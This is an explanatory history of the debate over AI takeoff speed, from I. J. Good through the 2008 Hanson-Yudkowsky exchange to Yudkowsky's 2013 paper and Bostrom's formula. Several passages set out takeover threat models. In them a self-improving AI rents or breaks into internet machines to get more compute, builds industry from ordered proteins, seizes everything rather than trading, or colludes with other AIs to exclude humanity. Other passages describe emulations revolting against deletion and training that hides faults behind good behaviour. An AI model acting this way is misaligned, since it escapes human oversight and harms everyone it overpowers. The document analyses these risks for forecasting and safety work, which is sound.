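# The dispute over AI takeoff speed, from the 2008 foom debate to the 2021 MIRI conversations and after

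## What an AI takeoff is

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from having modest influence on the world to having overwhelming influence. Since at least 2008, people who worry about advanced AI have disagreed about how this period would unfold. This question is separate from timelines, the number of years until very capable AI exists. Two forecasters can agree on the decade in which such AI will arrive and still expect different takeoffs.

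In the sudden-takeoff view, a single laboratory has an AI system that attracts little notice, and the economy looks much as it did the year before. Then, within days or months, the system becomes so capable that nobody outside the laboratory, and perhaps nobody inside it, can stop it. In the extreme form of this view, called "foom", one AI system improves itself so fast that it outgrows the rest of the world. In the gradualist view, slightly weaker systems from many developers will have transformed the world before anyone builds one that strong. AI will already be doing much of the work in offices and research departments, and output will be growing at rates no living person has seen.

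The best-known early exchange was a series of blog posts in late 2008 by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist. Yudkowsky worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of machines smarter than people. MIRI later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought foom was likely and Hanson did not. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their makers intend), became the leading gradualist with an essay in 2018.

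Two organisations supplied much of the evidence that both camps cite. AI Impacts, a small research group, looks for clues about the future of AI in history and other sources. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker whose main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, produced long forecasting reports. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and dates the start of its work on AI safety to 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

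### Good's argument

The idea behind foom dates back at least to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good wrote that people could put a good enough machine "to work designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. The version usually quoted is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first ultraintelligent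 machine is the last invention people need ever make. He wanted it built early because he thought human survival depended on it.

The argument's claims are hard to fault, but they don't include a rate of improvement. The second machine might take an afternoon to design or thirty years, and each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. The machines also don't all have to belong to one project. The argument starts only once a machine has outdone everyone at everything, while much of the later dispute is about how AI affects the world before then.

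Recursive self-improvement is the general name for Good's loop, in which AI improves AI and each gain in ability speeds up the next. Such a loop can exist and have little effect. Katja Grace of AI Impacts gave a worked example in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), part of an online reading group. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's own staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time and make the next improvement about 1.0005 times as fast. If Google's products also organised its employees' thoughts and ran their days, a 10% improvement in all of them might make the staff nearly 10% more productive, and the loop would start to have a substantial effect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the word "crossover" for the point past which a system's improvement comes mainly from its own actions rather than from the work of others.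 Grace observed that somebody who thinks crossover is close needs to worry mostly about what follows it, while somebody who thinks it very hard for one project to supply most of its own inputs should pay more attention to the years before.

The parts of the loop also run at different speeds. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, split it into AI that writes better AI software, AI that designs better chips, and AI with robots that builds more chips. Training a new leading model takes roughly three months. Getting a new chip design into factories and making a useful number of chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. If the software part alone is strong enough, the result is a software intelligence explosion, which could be over before much changed outside the data centres. If progress has to wait for factories, the takeoff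 will be less sudden and easy to notice.

### Bostrom's three speeds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a takeoff as the transition from roughly human-level general machine intelligence to superintelligence, which is far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom expected a fast or moderate takeoff, though he did not exclude a slow one. Grace found the argument for this expectation too qualitative. She agreed that interest and effort will surely grow as AI approaches human level, but pointed out that they grow in many fields without one project coming to rival the rest of the world.

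Bostrom's scale is awkward to use because neither end of the interval is an event that anyone could date. A system can be far better than people at some kinds of work and worse at others for years. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) also describes the criteria for a takeoff having happened as generally ambiguous. Christiano had avoided the problem by defining takeoff speed in terms of economic growth. In a "slow" takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

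In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) proposed measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers. On the classic fast view, AI first improves itself for some months with little physical effect, then delivers centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the same kind of transformation takes years, and its physical signs appear earlier. Cotra suspects that most people who are unworried about AI expect no takeoff at all, only research that goes modestly faster or keeps up its present pace.

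"Slow" has at least two conflicting meanings. A takeoff that is slow for Christiano could be over within a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon, a writer on the LessWrong forum, objected that people use "slow" to mean smooth, and that a smooth takeoff may well arrive sooner because early AI systems are already helping to build later ones. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares the two takeoffs as curves on the same axes. The "slow" curve is higher at every point, because in a sudden takeoff AI does rather little until the end.

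### Speed, continuity and locality

Separating three questions clears up much of the confusion. The first is how much calendar time the takeoff takes. The second is whether progress continues earlier trends or jumps well above them. The third is whether one project pulls far ahead of everyone else (a local takeoff) or many developers advance together (a distributed one).

Whether progress is continuous depends on the trend it is compared with. In AI the usual trend comes from scaling, which means making systems more capable by training larger models on more data with more computing power. Because better algorithms get more out of the same chips, forecasters often use effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted upward for better algorithms. If a developer uses ten times as much computing power, and its new algorithms need only a third as much for a given result,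 effective compute rises thirtyfold. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in recent years a thousandfold increase in effective compute has produced about one improvement as large as that from GPT-2 to GPT-3, two of OpenAI's early language models. A system that appeared when this trend predicted would be continuous progress even if it shocked the public. A discontinuity is a system so capable that the trend would have taken many more years to reach its level.

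Continuous progress can be extremely fast. For example, a measure of AI capability might double in twelve months, then in six, then in three, with each doubling taking half as long as the last. Ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, would take just under two years, and the tenth would take about seventeen hours. The curve would have no jumps, and someone who spotted the pattern early could predict all of it. Conversely, *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, points out that progress that is slow overall can still include surprising breakthroughs.

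A fast takeoff also doesn't have to be local. Hanson thought that AI could make the world economy double in months. An economy that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly over whether one small team could keep such gains to itself.

The least intuitive combination is a continuous takeoff that one project still wins. Winning here means gaining what Bostrom termed a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Many gradualists assumed that smooth progress ruled this out, since rivals would stay close behind the leader and could join forces against it. Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, though he granted Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times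 faster.

Kokotajlo's model has several projects, each producing innovations at its own rate. A project can publish an innovation or hoard it, and it can use everything public plus whatever it has hoarded. The project with the largest private hoard therefore has the most to work with, even though the others together invent more. If it also invents slightly faster than its nearest rival, the gap widens. Kokotajlo used military history to estimate how large a gap would be enough. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and on this view a great power thirty years ahead of everyone during the industrial era could have conquered the world. If history moved 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead would be between 0.3 and 3 years. Secrets can last that long. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to make a bomb.

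From this, Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage in Christiano's kind of future at 30% or more. The estimate deserves little weight because it rests on analogy, and because Kokotajlo reported an important flaw in one of the key arguments and revised the overall view in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. But the example shows that the two questions are separate, since one project gains a decisive advantage in it without anything jumping above trend.

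The answers about speed, continuity and locality are still correlated, which is why people so often argue about them as if they were one thing. A fast takeoff leaves rivals less time to copy the leader, and a large jump is more likely than a small step to leave them far behind. Christiano made roughly this point in a comment on Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). If AI research suddenly went from a small part of the world's wealth to nearly all of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%, but the same change wouldn't matter much if it happened slowly. Christiano thought the sudden version was not too likely, and he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without rapid change.

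### Why the answer matters

Takeoff speed matters most obviously because it affects how much warning people get. Laws, treaties and safety research take years, and if takeoff is sudden, that work has to be done before AI looks dangerous to most people. *Redefining Fast Takeoff*, an essay from MIRI's 2019 summer fellows programme, attributes to Bostrom the view that a slow takeoff should be reasonably safe, because humanity would have time to coordinate and solve the alignment problem. But Bostrom used "slow" to mean decades at least. Christiano's slow takeoff could give governments only about four years of warning, in the form of visibly strange economic growth.

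Takeoff speed also affects whether developers can practise alignment on weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Developers today find that users can talk a language model into ignoring its safety rules, and they patch the fault in the next version. If capabilities grow continuously, they can keep testing and correcting alignment methods in this way. Sotala (2016), in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, wrote that if a hard takeoff is possible, getting the AI's values right on the first try becomes much more important. But gradual progress helps only to the extent that faults show up. Developers fix the problems they and their customers notice, and training that rewards a system for looking well behaved may hide the remaining problems without removing them. Good behaviour in a long run of weak systems would then be poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

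Finally, the speed of the takeoff and what drives it affect who ends up with power. Cotra argues that a country six months ahead in AI would probably be able to impose its will on everyone else if that lead put its weapons technology centuries ahead. The same six months would give it a much smaller advantage if AI sped up research only modestly. Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion driven by software alone to happen first in the United States, with power concentrated among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. An explosion that also needs better chips would give some power to countries that supply the semiconductor industry, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it needs new factories and robots too, they think China and the Gulf states may be more heavily involved, because they have strong industry and looser regulation.

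## 2008: The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky held their 2008 debate on the blog Overcoming Bias, answering each other in long posts, sometimes daily. They debated again on stage in 2011, and Yudkowsky wrote a technical paper on the subject in 2013. By Yudkowsky's account, most people who rejected foom objected to the claim that it would be fast, while Hanson objected to the claim that it would be local.

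### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began with a thought experiment about a company called UberTool. People use tools to improve other tools, and sometimes these improvements form a circle, with each better tool helping to improve the next. When the circle is short and the links are strong, the whole set can improve very quickly for a while. UberTool believes it has found such a set. It plans to sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements for its own engineers, who will use them to make better tools still. When its costs are low enough, it plans to expand suddenly and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that such bursts of improvement usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

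The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart had picked the most powerful invention of the century, understood what it was for, and had a skilled team working on tools that improve tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson saw no sign that the tools had made the team radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. He argued that useful tools take thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

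Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could never have outgrown the world, but for a different reason. A word processor speeds up typing and editing, but most of the work of writing happens in the writer's head. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much effort went into fighting the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would shrink to 2%. Most of the progress his team used also came from outside, including chips, electricity and other people's research. A group that produces 1% of the progress it uses, and makes its own staff 50% more productive, advances only 0.5% faster. To outgrow the world, a project has to produce most of the progress it uses. Yudkowsky thought an AI could do this because it would do the thinking itself. If he was right, Engelbart's failure is good evidence that small groups with better tools can't outgrow the world, but much weaker evidence about a machine that replaces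 the people using the tools.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson based his expectations about AI on economic history, in which he saw long periods of steady growth, each ending when a much faster mode of growth appeared with little warning. He counted perhaps four such transitions: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He thought the last three had raised growth rates by similar factors, about a hundred in the case of farming. Judging by the earlier gaps, another transition was perhaps already due and would be well overdue in a century. It would take a few years at most, and afterwards the economy would double every week to every month. Hanson meant the growth of a whole economy, with many owners and competing firms.

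Hanson thought some transitions had few winners and others had many mainly because of differences in how much information leaked. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any other on Earth, whereas farming and industry spread to people who hadn't invented them, because a neighbour could watch a farmer sow and a foreign firm could copy a factory. He expected the leader in a new technology to get further ahead when quality depends on a few crucial design choices, and to stay closer to the others when competitors share standards, buy from each other and learn about each other's work.

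### Optimization, cascades, insight and cycles

Yudkowsky preferred to measure what he called optimization power, the ability to hit a small target in a large space of possibilities. He thought population and output were the wrong measures. Almost no random arrangement of a car's parts will drive, so a process that reliably produces working cars must be doing a great deal of optimization. Natural selection optimizes blindly over many generations, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

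Yudkowsky argued that the speed of such a process depends on how many good improvements lie close to the current design, how many resources go into the search, and how efficiently the searcher uses them. He thought several things could make progress jump even if nobody tried harder. One is a cascade, in which one improvement makes other kinds possible. For example, farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing. Farming also fed cities, where some people could spend their lives on one subject. Another is insight, a piece of knowledge that makes a range of problems easy to solve, as calculus did in physics. Yudkowsky thought a team with an insight into intelligence might jump ahead of every team without it.

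In a cycle, the output of a process feeds back into its input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons, some of which split further atoms. If *k* is the average number of further splits that each split causes, the reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes, but at 0.9994 the reaction would have died out. Fermi had calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the reactor's 56th and 57th layers, so its behavior with 56 layers was a poor guide to its behavior with 57.

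### Recursion

Yudkowsky's case centered on recursion, by which he meant an AI redesigning the algorithms it thinks with. In his view, nothing in history had done this to any great extent. Brains had not redesigned the natural selection that built them, nor had science redesigned the human brain. There were rare partial exceptions, such as the evolution of sex, which changed how natural selection worked. An AI that found a better way to store and retrieve memories, for example, could install the new method in itself and approach its next problem with a better mind.

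Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings grow in a straight line, *y* = *mt*, where *m* is the yearly payment and *t* is time. If the owner reinvests it, growth depends on the amount already there, so *dy/dt* = *my*, and the solution is the exponential *y* = *e*^(*mt*). Adding this kind of feedback to a process that is already accelerating can produce far more extreme growth. For example, the equation *dy/dt* = *e*^*y*, starting from zero, reaches infinity at *t* = 1. Yudkowsky used these equations to explain why he didn't expect old trends to continue, though he didn't believe that any such equation would describe a real AI.

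Recursion can also stall. An optimizing compiler makes other programs run faster. In Yudkowsky's simplified example, one makes itself 20% faster and uses the time saved to find a few more improvements. The total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never passes 25%. Each round adds a fifth as much as the one before, so *k* is 0.2. A more impressive case was Eurisko, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. Eurisko could modify its own rules of thumb, including the rules it used to modify rules, and it became champion at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. Then it stopped finding improvements, and Lenat couldn't get it to progress further.

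Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode. Growth at a pace that people could follow would need exactly the right degree of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a narrow keyhole. The mathematics of feedback doesn't establish this. In the equation *dy/dt* = *y*^*p*, starting from *y* = 1, growth is exponential if *p* is 1, and *y* becomes infinite in a finite time if *p* is more than 1. But for any value of *p* between 0 and 1, *y* neither stalls nor explodes, because it grows forever at a falling percentage rate. When *p* is one half, for example, *y* is (1 + *t*/2)². Whether the range that people could follow is narrow therefore depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and on how fast the machines run.

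Yudkowsky's evidence that improvements don't get much harder came from human evolution. By the figure he used, people and chimpanzees share about 95% of their DNA, and their ancestors separated only a few million years ago. The human brain is about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times. Yet only humans have developed science and industry. Natural selection, a blind process exerting roughly constant pressure, seems to have produced this difference without sharply diminishing returns. The change didn't require a hundred times the brain tissue or a thousand times the genes. Yudkowsky also saw a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, with ability rising sharply once the last necessary part is in place. He called this only a light suggestion, because a few million years is long enough for many separate changes to add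 up.

The comparison is evidence against the idea that each step towards human intelligence must be vastly harder than the last, but it is weaker evidence about the steps beyond human intelligence. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2013), thought that those steps would get smaller, because self-reinforcing processes in the real world eventually level off. He also pointed out that clever people who spend their lives studying intelligence don't seem to get any smarter. This does little to weaken Yudkowsky's argument, since none of those people can edit their own brains. Caplan is probably right that such processes level off, but growth that levels off far above human ability would still be enough for foom.

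### Do past growth rates apply?

Hanson and Yudkowsky clashed most directly over what the historical record could show. Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power for a given price, which human engineers had sustained while thinking at human speed. He said he would be indignant if progress didn't speed up once minds running a million times faster took over the engineering. He wouldn't name a new doubling time, because he thought reasoning about causes in a wholly new situation could support only loose, qualitative conclusions. He objected that Hanson's estimate for the next transition didn't depend on what caused it. Yudkowsky could believe in a doubling time of about seven years if the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, but he thought a superintelligence that rewrites itself should produce doubling times far shorter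 than a month.

Hanson replied that anyone thinking about something new has to use concepts learned from old things. His came from the economics of growth, where thousands of researchers had tried them out on many cases over decades, whereas Yudkowsky had made up his own. So Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's concepts. If changes to the process of invention matter most, the largest accelerations should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. Of five dramatic events in the fossil record, perhaps two fitted this pattern. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

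Yudkowsky answered that he had never meant anything so simple. He said that changes to the process of invention are rare, and that an ordinary innovation can have a huge effect by opening up new possibilities. He also thought that growth was a poor measure of progress in design. If a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but burns 10% more energy, and the supply of rabbits is limited, the better design may lead to fewer wolves. Hanson had already asked why the next change to the process of invention should be expected to cause an acceleration if earlier changes of that kind hadn't caused the past ones.

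Yudkowsky was right that past growth rates set no limit here. Hanson's own historical series consists of trends that broke, and someone who had extrapolated the farming economy would have missed the industrial one. Hanson himself gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his series would not continue roughly as before. But the absence of a limit doesn't show how fast an AI takeoff would be. A theory that fits almost any history of growth gets little support from that history, and Yudkowsky had to justify more than a general speed-up, because he expected the decisive jump to take weeks or hours. Qualitative reasoning about feedback couldn't establish that timescale, so he needed more specific claims about minds and computers.

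### Content versus architecture

One of those claims was that intelligence depends mostly on architecture, the basic design of the mind, and that a few deep insights could greatly improve it. Hanson thought intelligence depends more on a large stock of accumulated content. He had worked as a computer researcher for nine years, and he took his view partly from Lenat, who decided after Eurisko that AI systems learned slowly because they knew so little. Lenat then started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and learn for itself. If Lenat was right, a leading AI project would need far more content than a small team could produce alone, and its rivals could build on much of the same content.

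Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He suggested replacing all the English names in a program with random strings of letters to see what it could still do. Deep Blue, the chess computer, would play just as well. Cyc might still be able to count and check some simple logic, but in Yudkowsky's view it had never known anything about the real world. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France" in the right order without the animal learning any geography. Hanson replied that if someone replaced every word a person heard or spoke with a random one, that person couldn't hold a conversation either.

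Hanson made the point about content better in a 2010 post that compared minds with cities. New York is worth trillions because of how it is organised, and nobody fully understands why it works. But nobody fears that a planner will discover a grand theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer the world. Cities work well because people have got many details right, and Hanson thought the same was true of minds.

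Yudkowsky's examples show that stored sentences are useless without the machinery to understand them, but this is a problem for typed-in facts more than for content in general. A system might need both excellent machinery and an enormous amount of learned material, in which case the team with the best design would still have to acquire the material. If a good enough design could gather its own content quickly, however, Hanson's argument would lose most of its force.

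### Could one team keep the lead?

Yudkowsky also thought that computer hardware was far ahead of AI theory. The processors of 2008 ran at about two billion steps a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second. Once somebody found the right algorithms, high-quality thought might suddenly run at computer speed. An AI improving itself slowly on a thousand processors could also rent more, or break into poorly secured machines across the internet. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made it only ten times as fast at improving itself, every later improvement would benefit from all the extra hardware. He compared this to adding uranium to Fermi's pile.

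Yudkowsky doubted that sharing discoveries would keep rival AI projects level. He thought that developers of nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom, might all advance together if they traded discoveries. But he thought AI projects had much less in common, so an improvement to one system might be useless in another. Even if everyone shared everything up to a certain day, one more discovery might give its owner the option of taking over the world.

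Hanson thought that futurists consistently overestimate how self-sufficient a small group can be. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, he argued, but so do groups that trade, and those remain far ahead. He asked why one AI's innovations wouldn't soon spread to others, and why it would choose to fight when it could trade. He found it especially hard to believe that a week-old AI could order a few proteins by post and use them to build an industry more powerful than the rest of the world's. Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes, which make the proteins in every living cell, are already fairly general molecular factories. He also argued that an AI with goals unlike ours would take everything if doing so got it 1,000 units of what it wanted and trading got it only 10.

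By 30 November Hanson had identified what he found hardest to accept, which was that an AI's ability would double in something like an hour. At that pace the contest would be over before any rival could react, so the disagreement about locality was partly a disagreement about speed. By his own figures, Hanson was relying heavily on advances leaking to rivals. He guessed that the first project to emulate a human brain would be at most about a year ahead of the next. In an economy that doubles every month, a one-year lead that nobody copied would amount to a factor of about 4,000.

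Progress spread across many AI projects wouldn't necessarily have reassured Yudkowsky. He could imagine the projects trading improvements and taking off together. People still wouldn't be able to install those improvements in their own brains, and the AIs might reach a compromise among themselves that left humanity out.

### Shulman and Miller on brain emulations

Hanson expected machine intelligence to come first from brain emulations, or "ems", software copies of particular human brains. He thought dozens of groups would try to make an em once an attempt cost less than a billion dollars. The first to succeed might earn trillions by selling ems that worked for less than people, but competitors would soon follow.

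Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term future of AI, challenged this in two guest posts. In the first, he imagined a project that learns to run an emulated engineer for less than a human engineer's wage. The project can then copy its staff, and hardware becomes its main constraint. Shulman measured knowledge as *s*, the researcher-years already spent on improving the software. He used *h* for the amount of hardware and *e* for the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate *ds/dt* = *h* × *e*, and *e* rises as *s* does. In the simplest case, where *e* is proportional to *s*, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, and ten times the hardware makes the intervals ten times shorter. A government that seized the project and gave it the country's server farms could turn steady progress into an explosion.

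Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. A firm that makes ems cheaply will earn profits, but anyone with money can pay for research into making them cheaper. Using its own ems also costs the firm the rent that others would have paid for them. The economist James Miller added that a firm that was behind but had good prospects could raise all the capital it needed. Shulman answered that the leader's money would buy far more research, because the leader could run ems while its rivals had to hire people. That reply seems right for as long as the leader keeps its method secret and doesn't sell ems to its rivals, which again depends on how soon the method leaks.

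In his second post, Shulman argued that the ems in Hanson's economy would revolt unless their owners had very strong methods of control, because millions of copies would face deletion whenever a better-trained em took their jobs. He also argued that a government with such methods could use an army of loyal ems to take over the world. Hanson thought milder measures would be enough, such as remote repossession, gradual replacement and a cheap retirement in slow virtual reality.

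Miller's guest post described a takeoff that would be dangerous despite years of warning. The first em would be extremely expensive. A group with $300 million might rent about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours, just to prove it could be done. Everyone would then expect computing to get cheaper and ems to transform society within their lifetimes. Miller thought governments would spend trillions trying to be first. The United States and China might both prefer to go slowly and make the technology safe, but each might still take enormous risks for fear of losing. Hanson replied that such races can be self-fulfilling, because almost any major technology becomes a total war if enough people believe it is one. He wanted a reason to think ems or AI were different.

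### Agreement and odds

The two men still agreed about a good deal. On 18 November Hanson listed the points he thought they shared. Machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and it would more likely than not arrive within a century. It could come from emulation or from programs that people wrote directly. Long-term trends were suggestive but not strong evidence, and some people should be working on how to make machine intelligence friendly. Hanson later accepted that if foom was coming and nobody could prevent all attempts at it, the only reasonable strategy was to try to be first with an AI whose goals were known and carefully chosen.

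They differed modestly over which route would succeed first, with Hanson favouring emulation and Yudkowsky favouring direct programming. Their largest disagreement was about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought that Yudkowsky put it above 10%. Hanson's estimate excludes the emulation scenarios that worried Shulman. The 10% figure seems to understate Yudkowsky's view, since he wrote on 1 December that a fast, local jump in capability was likely at some point in the development of AI.

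## 2011–2017: Returns on self-improvement and AlphaGo Zero

### The Jane Street debate

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2011, in front of an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. In Yudkowsky's scenario, which he called "a brain in a box in a basement", a small team adds a few deep insights of its own to the published research and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Hanson compared this to Captain Nemo, the fictional inventor who develops a whole submarine technology on an island with a few helpers. When someone asked what kind of explosion would convince him, Hanson said that steady progress in self-improving software wouldn't give one team much of an advantage. The team would need some insight that made its software vastly better at improving itself than anyone else's.

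A lot therefore depended on how many insights were still missing. Yudkowsky guessed about ten, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. This was partly an impression from reading about what cognitive science did and didn't yet understand. He also argued that the brain's design can't be very complicated, because human DNA holds about 750 megabytes of information, at least 90% of it is junk, and by his figure only about 30,000 genes build the entire body. Hanson answered, as he had about Engelbart's tools, that innovation depends mostly on working out details.

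A small genome limits how complicated the brain's initial design can be, but not how much a person has to learn afterwards. Hanson thought a machine in a basement would be far behind unless it could inherit what people already know. Yudkowsky answered that chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas as people and know some things people don't, such as how to fish for ants with a stick, yet they don't do better than people in any branch of science. Hanson suspected that the human advantage came more from living in groups that could work together. Christiano later answered the chimpanzee comparison differently.

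They also returned to whether AI projects would share discoveries. Yudkowsky compared the projects of the day to separate species, because they mostly wrote their own code. Hanson pointed to Silicon Valley, where companies accept that departing employees will take secrets because they expect to learn their neighbours' secrets the same way. Yudkowsky considered this a weaker form of publication. He couldn't think of any group of firms that shared discoveries only with one another.

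### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to reduce the dispute to one quantity, the return on reinvested cognitive work. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster processors or better algorithms, and the return is how much more thinking these let it do. Yudkowsky again used *k*, the multiplication factor of Fermi's reactor, as a metaphor for this return, and described three futures.

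If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Suppose *w* units of work on self-improvement yield only log(*w*) units of extra ability. An AI that starts with 1,000 units gains about 6.908 (using natural logarithms). If it reinvests that gain, its total gain rises to 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this future, researchers can build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million such machines accomplish little more than one, and hiring people is cheaper.

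If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", which Yudkowsky attributed roughly to Hanson. The world economy already grows exponentially because people reinvest what they produce. In this scenario, AI gradually takes over more of the work, and the growth rate rises smoothly until output doubles every one to twelve months. Each AI contributes only a small part of the progress.

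The third future, the "intelligence explosion", requires *k* to be well above 1 and the returns to arrive quickly. Fermi's reactor shows why the delay matters. About 0.6% of its neutrons came late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without these, *k* would have been below 1, so every round of growth had to wait for them, and the output took two minutes to double. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k* of 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories faces a similar delay, while one that can rewrite its own software, or buy or steal time on other people's servers, can reinvest almost at once.

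Yudkowsky looked in several places for evidence about the size of the return. Chess offered some support for the fizzle, since a fixed program needs exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in playing strength. But chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware, and an AI could invest in better algorithms as well as in more computing power.

Yudkowsky's main evidence against the fizzle was still human evolution, but he now compared its stages. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus*, an earlier and smaller-brained relative, to *Homo erectus*. He called this version "incredibly oversimplified" but thought a more careful one supported about the same conclusion.

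He was cautious about attributing human intelligence to brain size. Human brains are around four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but selection can change the size of an organ quickly. If enlarging an ape's brain were enough to make a human, humans would probably have evolved sooner, so he inferred that most of the difference lay in better algorithms. Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, so selection favors a larger brain only if it leads to more surviving offspring. The continued growth of human ancestors' brains suggests that better algorithms were making extra tissue more valuable. Each improvement in an AI's software might likewise increase what it gains from more hardware.

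The value of *k* is hard to estimate from human evolution, because natural selection depends on how many offspring an individual has, not on ability itself. If early humans were mainly competing with each other, a slightly cleverer individual could have had many more children even while each addition to the brain produced a smaller gain in ability than the last.

In his section on local and distributed explosions, Yudkowsky asked why the country that knows most doesn't pull further and further ahead, if knowledge helps to produce more knowledge. He answered that knowledge crosses borders. China was growing faster than Australia because it could easily import what others had already worked out. Human ancestors did pull further and further ahead of chimpanzees, because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to the chimpanzee population. A project therefore needs more than a high return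 on reinvestment to outgrow the world. Its improvements must also compound faster than they spread to others, which is close to what Hanson had been saying since 2008.

In *New report*, a summary of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky wrote that Good's ultraintelligent machine would be sufficient to start an intelligence explosion but was probably far more than necessary. He didn't estimate *k* for any real system. He proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it. Forecasters began putting estimated returns into such equations about a decade later.

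### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) contains a simpler expression:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose outside researchers supply 10 units of effort a month, the AI supplies one unit a month for each point of its intelligence, and each extra point takes 10 units. When the AI has 10 points, it contributes as much as the researchers do and gains 2 points a month. At 100 points it gains 11 a month, and at 1,000 points it gains 101. It goes from 10 points to 1,000 in a little over three years.

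Now suppose recalcitrance rises with intelligence, so that the next point requires 10 units at level 10, 100 at level 100 and 1,000 at level 1,000. The monthly gain falls from 2 points to 1.1 and then to 1.01. The same climb now takes about 79 years, even though the AI does more and more of the work on itself.

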